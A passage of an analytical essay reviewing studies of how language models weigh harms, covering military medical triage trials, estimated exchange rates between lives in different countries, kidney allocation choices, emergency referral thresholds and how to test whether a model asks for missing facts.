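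A larger test had more favourable results. McVay, de Visser and colleagues report in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that 64 military medical staff preferred an aligned system to an unaligned one in 85% of forced choices. The correlation between alignment and trust was only about 0.22, so alignment would explain roughly 5% of the variation in trust. British scientists ran similar trials in October 2025 and told the medics only afterwards that the decisions had come from AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results. The American programme has moved into a second phase that includes cybersecurity and decisions with no human in the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors.

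Even a strong correlation would show only that people trust a system whose priorities match their own, not that those priorities are right. Cohn and colleagues accept that this kind of triage has no established correct answers to check them against.

### Lives against lives

Developers who don't set a model's priorities still get some. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), estimated them by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. From the choices they fitted a curve for each kind of outcome, in which utility depends on the logarithm of the number:

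*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Setting two such curves equal gives an exchange rate, the number of lives in one country that the model treats as worth one life in another. Measured this way, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

On a logarithmic curve, saving 20 people instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 2,000 instead of 1,000, so the thousandth person counts for far less than the tenth. This resembles the psychic numbing that may have affected the experts, and it conflicts with the sum rule, which counts every death equally. The curve also makes exchange rates sensitive to differences in *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate between them is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. When *a* is 1, increasing that difference by 0.9 multiplies the rate by about 2.5.

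Shifts of this size do occur. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put such choices to five models, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. Changing the task changed exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47, so a model that valued two lives equally in one context might value one of them about two and a half times as much as the other in a different context. The models mostly kept the same broad ranking of outcomes. Paraphrasing the question had a much smaller effect, which explains why the models' values had looked stable in earlier checks.

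Trhlik and colleagues argue that the plain question is just another context, with tendencies of its own. A defender of fixed values could object that a model writing a Reddit post is imitating Reddit, and that only the plain question reveals what the model itself prefers. Trhlik and colleagues seem right for practical purposes, because hospitals and armies will always use a model for some task, and they can't predict how it will behave there from an exchange rate measured without a task.

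The order of the options also affects the decisions. In a companion experiment on opinions about countries, such as which has the more interesting culture, only about 80% of decisions stayed the same when the researchers swapped the two options. Those questions weren't about harms, but a weighing of harms shouldn't depend on which group is listed first.

Models agree most with people, and with one another, when the case is easy. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports the most agreement when the dilemma strongly suggested a numerical answer, and less when the models had to compare dissimilar lives. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. Most models favoured younger patients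 and lighter drinkers, as most people do, but they disagreed with people about dependants and about how to rank the three factors.

The models were also much less divided than people. People went against the majority in 17.3% of their answers, while the models' figures ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets many people against one model answering 60 times, and a single person who answered 60 times might be just as steady. More importantly, the models rarely chose to flip a coin when the experiment allowed it. If two patients have equal claims, a coin flip is arguably the fairest way to choose, and a model that always picks the same kind of patient gives the other kind no chance.

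### Separating the odds from the stakes

When a model makes a bad choice, it may have misjudged the probabilities or weighed the harms badly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguished these errors in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked models about patients who might need emergency care, requesting a probability in one query and a recommendation in another.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, and let *c* be the number of unnecessary referrals that would be as bad as one missed emergency. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of *p* × *c*, and referring them has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is better when

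*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency is above about 9%, and if the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The calculation also works in reverse, so a model that refers patients from about 17% upwards behaves as if *c* were 5. An unnecessary referral takes up a doctor's time that somebody else may need, so *c* partly weighs harm to one person against harm to another.

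The research began after an earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. But when Yamin and colleagues asked several models, including the one reportedly behind the service, for probabilities, they ranked a randomly chosen emergency above a randomly chosen other case at least 95% of the time. Telling the underlying model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%.

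That seems to be only partly a problem of weights. The improvement came without more false alarms, whereas changing the weights alone usually catches more emergencies only by raising more false alarms. The service also caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. So it may not have been applying any single *c* consistently. There were only 64 clear emergencies, all variations on a smaller set of written cases, and the researchers couldn't test the original service, which is no longer available.

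Without instructions, the models' values of *c* varied widely and changed with how much reasoning the model did before answering. With instructions, the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the requested ratio closely when they could reason first. Claude models shifted towards the requested ratio, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. The smallest models hardly shifted when they answered without reasoning. A hospital could therefore state its weights in plain language and check whether the model followed them, which it cannot do with most doctors.

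### Noticing that a fact is missing

A probability doesn't indicate whether more information would help. A model might estimate a patient's risk at 30% when it has all her test results, or when its input omits that she is diabetic. In the second case, it should probably prompt the user for more information.

None of these experiments withheld a decisive fact and measured whether the model would ask for it. Drinkall left factual uncertainty out of the simulation. The coin in the kidney experiment allowed for moral indecision, but both patients' profiles were complete. *ARMOR 2025* counted any reply other than one of the three options as a refusal, and refusals as failures. A model that asked the commander what the 15 deaths were supposed to achieve would therefore have lost a mark, even though the proportionality judgement depends on the answer.

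A fair test would need cases where asking is a mistake, or a model that always asked would come top. The dam provides three:

- Each camper has a 50% chance of dying if the spillway opens, and the dam is very unlikely to fail before the camera picture arrives. The model should ask for the picture.
- Each camper has only a 10% chance of dying. Opening the spillway minimises expected deaths whether or not anyone is there, so the model should open it without asking.
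- The 50% chance is back, but there is a 3% chance that the dam will fail during the wait. The limit was about 1.7%, so the model should again open the spillway at once.

These answers assume that a death counts the same whether the operator causes or allows it, so the test would have to state that assumption. It would then measure whether the model recognises the value of a fact, not whether it shares the examiner's morals. Varying the wording and the numbers would help to show whether the model had worked out the fact's value or had just learned that cautious questions sound responsible.

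### Steadier than people, or just quieter?

The case for a learned model is strongest where people judge inconsistently, as the experts did about the headquarters. An army that used one model everywhere would at least treat similar villages alike, provided it kept the wording and the task the same too. Before a war, its lawyers could also test the model on thousands of invented cases, far more than an officer would agree to judge, and work out from its answers how much weight it gives each consideration, as Yamin and colleagues did.

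But the model has to learn how to weigh harms from human judgements, and people disagree. Suppose half of a group of experts would permit 50 deaths and the other half 500. A model trained to minimise its squared error would answer 275, a number that none of them gave. Suppose instead that the model learned from yes-or-no verdicts on an attack expected to kill 200 people, and 51% of the experts said yes. If it always gave the most likely answer, it would approve every such attack. The officer reading the answer would see only "yes", not the disagreement in the training data. The ratio model for attacks also relies on human ratings, though it does state its limit as a number.

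A developer could have the model report the split instead. An answer such as "Fifty-one per cent of these experts would approve" would accurately show the officer that the case is disputed, though she would still have to decide. The weights can also change without anybody intending it, for example when a supplier replaces the model with a newer version, so last year's check may no longer apply.

Stating the weights in the prompt, or leaving the final choice to arithmetic as Adams and colleagues do, makes part of the judgement visible again. The model then recognises that a wound is urgent or that a patient is probably having a heart attack, which it seems to be good at. But somebody has chosen the ratio or target and written it down, so the model is no longer weighing harms without a stated rule.
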